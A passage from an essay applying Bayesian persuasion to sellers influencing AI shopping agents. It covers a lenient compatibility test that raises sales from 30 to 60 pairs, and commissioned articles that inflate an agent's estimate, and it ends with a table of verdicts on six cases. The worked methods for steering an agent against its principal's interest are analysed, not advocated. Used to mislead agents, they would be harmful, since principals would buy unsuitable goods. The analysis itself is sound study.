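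This condition can be applied without knowing what a seller was thinking. If a company's records show that it compared two wordings of the same fact and kept the one that sold more, it was relying on presentation. But like the earlier definitions, this one misses a seller who tells the truth now in order to lie later.

### Selective truth

Choosing which facts an agent sees is harder to judge than choosing how to word them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selecting which accurate information to present might be manipulative, as when nutrition labels lead people to choose food for health instead of taste. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much selection can influence a perfectly rational listener when the persuader never lies. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct and must report the full outcome to a judge.

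Suppose Ana's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain pair suits her, and it buys a pair only if that chance is at least 50%, so it won't buy without more information. The seller offers a compatibility test that agents can run using what they know about their principals. The seller publishes exactly how the test works and can't alter the results. A perfectly accurate test would pass 30 of every 100 principals, so the seller would sell 30 pairs. It can sell more with a lenient test that passes everyone the pair suits and three-sevenths of those it doesn't.

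| Result for 100 principals | Pair suits them | Pair doesn't suit them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

By Bayes's rule, the chance that the pair suits someone who passes is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

A 50% chance that the pair suits the principal is just enough for the agent to buy, so the seller sells 60 pairs instead of 30. The agent knows that the pair suits only 30% of principals and that the seller designed the test to sell as many pairs as possible, but it still buys 60% of the time and is right to do so. Bayes's rule requires only that the agent's beliefs average out to the 30% it started with. They do, because the agent puts the chance that the pair is suitable at 50% for 60% of principals and at zero for the rest.

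A 50% threshold implies that a suitable pair helps Ana as much as an unsuitable one hurts her, say by $50. Among 100 principals, 30 gain $50 and 30 lose $50, so as a group they are no better off than without the test. A perfectly accurate test would have left the group $1,500 better off.

By the ideal-agent test, this isn't manipulation, even though Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the persuader as choosing information "with the intent of manipulating her action". The agent responds exactly as an informed ideal agent would, so there is no presentation effect. The seller could have designed a more helpful test, but choosing not to is hard bargaining, since sellers don't generally owe buyers the most helpful test possible.

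That verdict depends on the agent knowing how the seller designed the test. Kamenica (2019) includes this condition in the definition of Bayesian persuasion, which concerns people who understand how the information they receive came about. If agents took every pass at face value, the seller could pass all 100 principals. Seventy would get an unsuitable pair, and as a group they would lose $2,000. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting the persuader hide results, by contrast, doesn't change the outcome if the listener knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he reports. An agent that knows a result exists can treat silence as bad news.

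Real agents come fairly close to the rational listener in some respects. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models hearing from a prosecution or a defence revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes's rule requires, but they deviated in predictable ways even when the researchers told them to follow it. The model also simplifies real purchases by treating "suits Ana" as a state of the world. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, expects that in most cases nobody could list all the possible states.

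In the Prior case, the agent may not know how the articles came about. Suppose independent reviewers write favourably about 80% of good brands and 40% of mediocre ones, and the agent initially puts the chance that this brand is good at 30%. Three independent favourable articles would raise that to 77%. But the seller funded writers it knew to be enthusiastic, so three favourable articles would have appeared whether or not the brand was good. An agent that knew this would learn nothing from the number of articles and would stay at 30%, unless the facts in them gave it a reason to change its estimate. An agent with a 50% threshold for buying would therefore buy only if it didn't know how the writers were chosen.

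Ana's agent would probably fall somewhere in between. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a receiver that treats selected evidence as if nobody had selected it, but notes that the research it draws on supports too little scepticism rather than none. It also cites a 1996 result that when both sides in a lawsuit produce evidence, a jury that makes the same mistake still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. Rival brands might correct one another's articles in the same way, but a small headphone maker may not be able to afford articles of its own.

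The seller in Prior manipulates the agent if the seller wouldn't have paid for the articles had every reader known how it chose the writers. If it would have paid anyway, because the facts in them are worth knowing, it is advertising. Major medical journals address a similar problem by accepting a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, so readers can tell when results are missing. A public register of every article a brand commissioned, including those it dropped, would let agents discount the published ones correctly.

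The table applies the test to all six cases.

| Case | What an informed ideal agent would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Ignore a slot that it knows is for sale | Manipulation, if the slot sways Ana's agent |
| Frame | Treat the two return rates as equal | Manipulation if the seller chose the wording because it sells better and it sways the agent; otherwise at most an innocent mistake |
| Prior | Weigh the facts in the articles but not their number | Manipulation if the seller relied on agents not knowing how it chose the writers and they overcount the articles; otherwise advertising |
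| Data sheet | Give the test the weight it deserves | Information, even if Ana's agent overrates it |
| Kind steer | Ignore the position and consider the volume limit on its merits | Manipulation for a good cause; stating the reason and not relying on position would make it information |
| Tie | Take either pair | Not manipulation, though the marketplace may have broken a promise about how it ranks |
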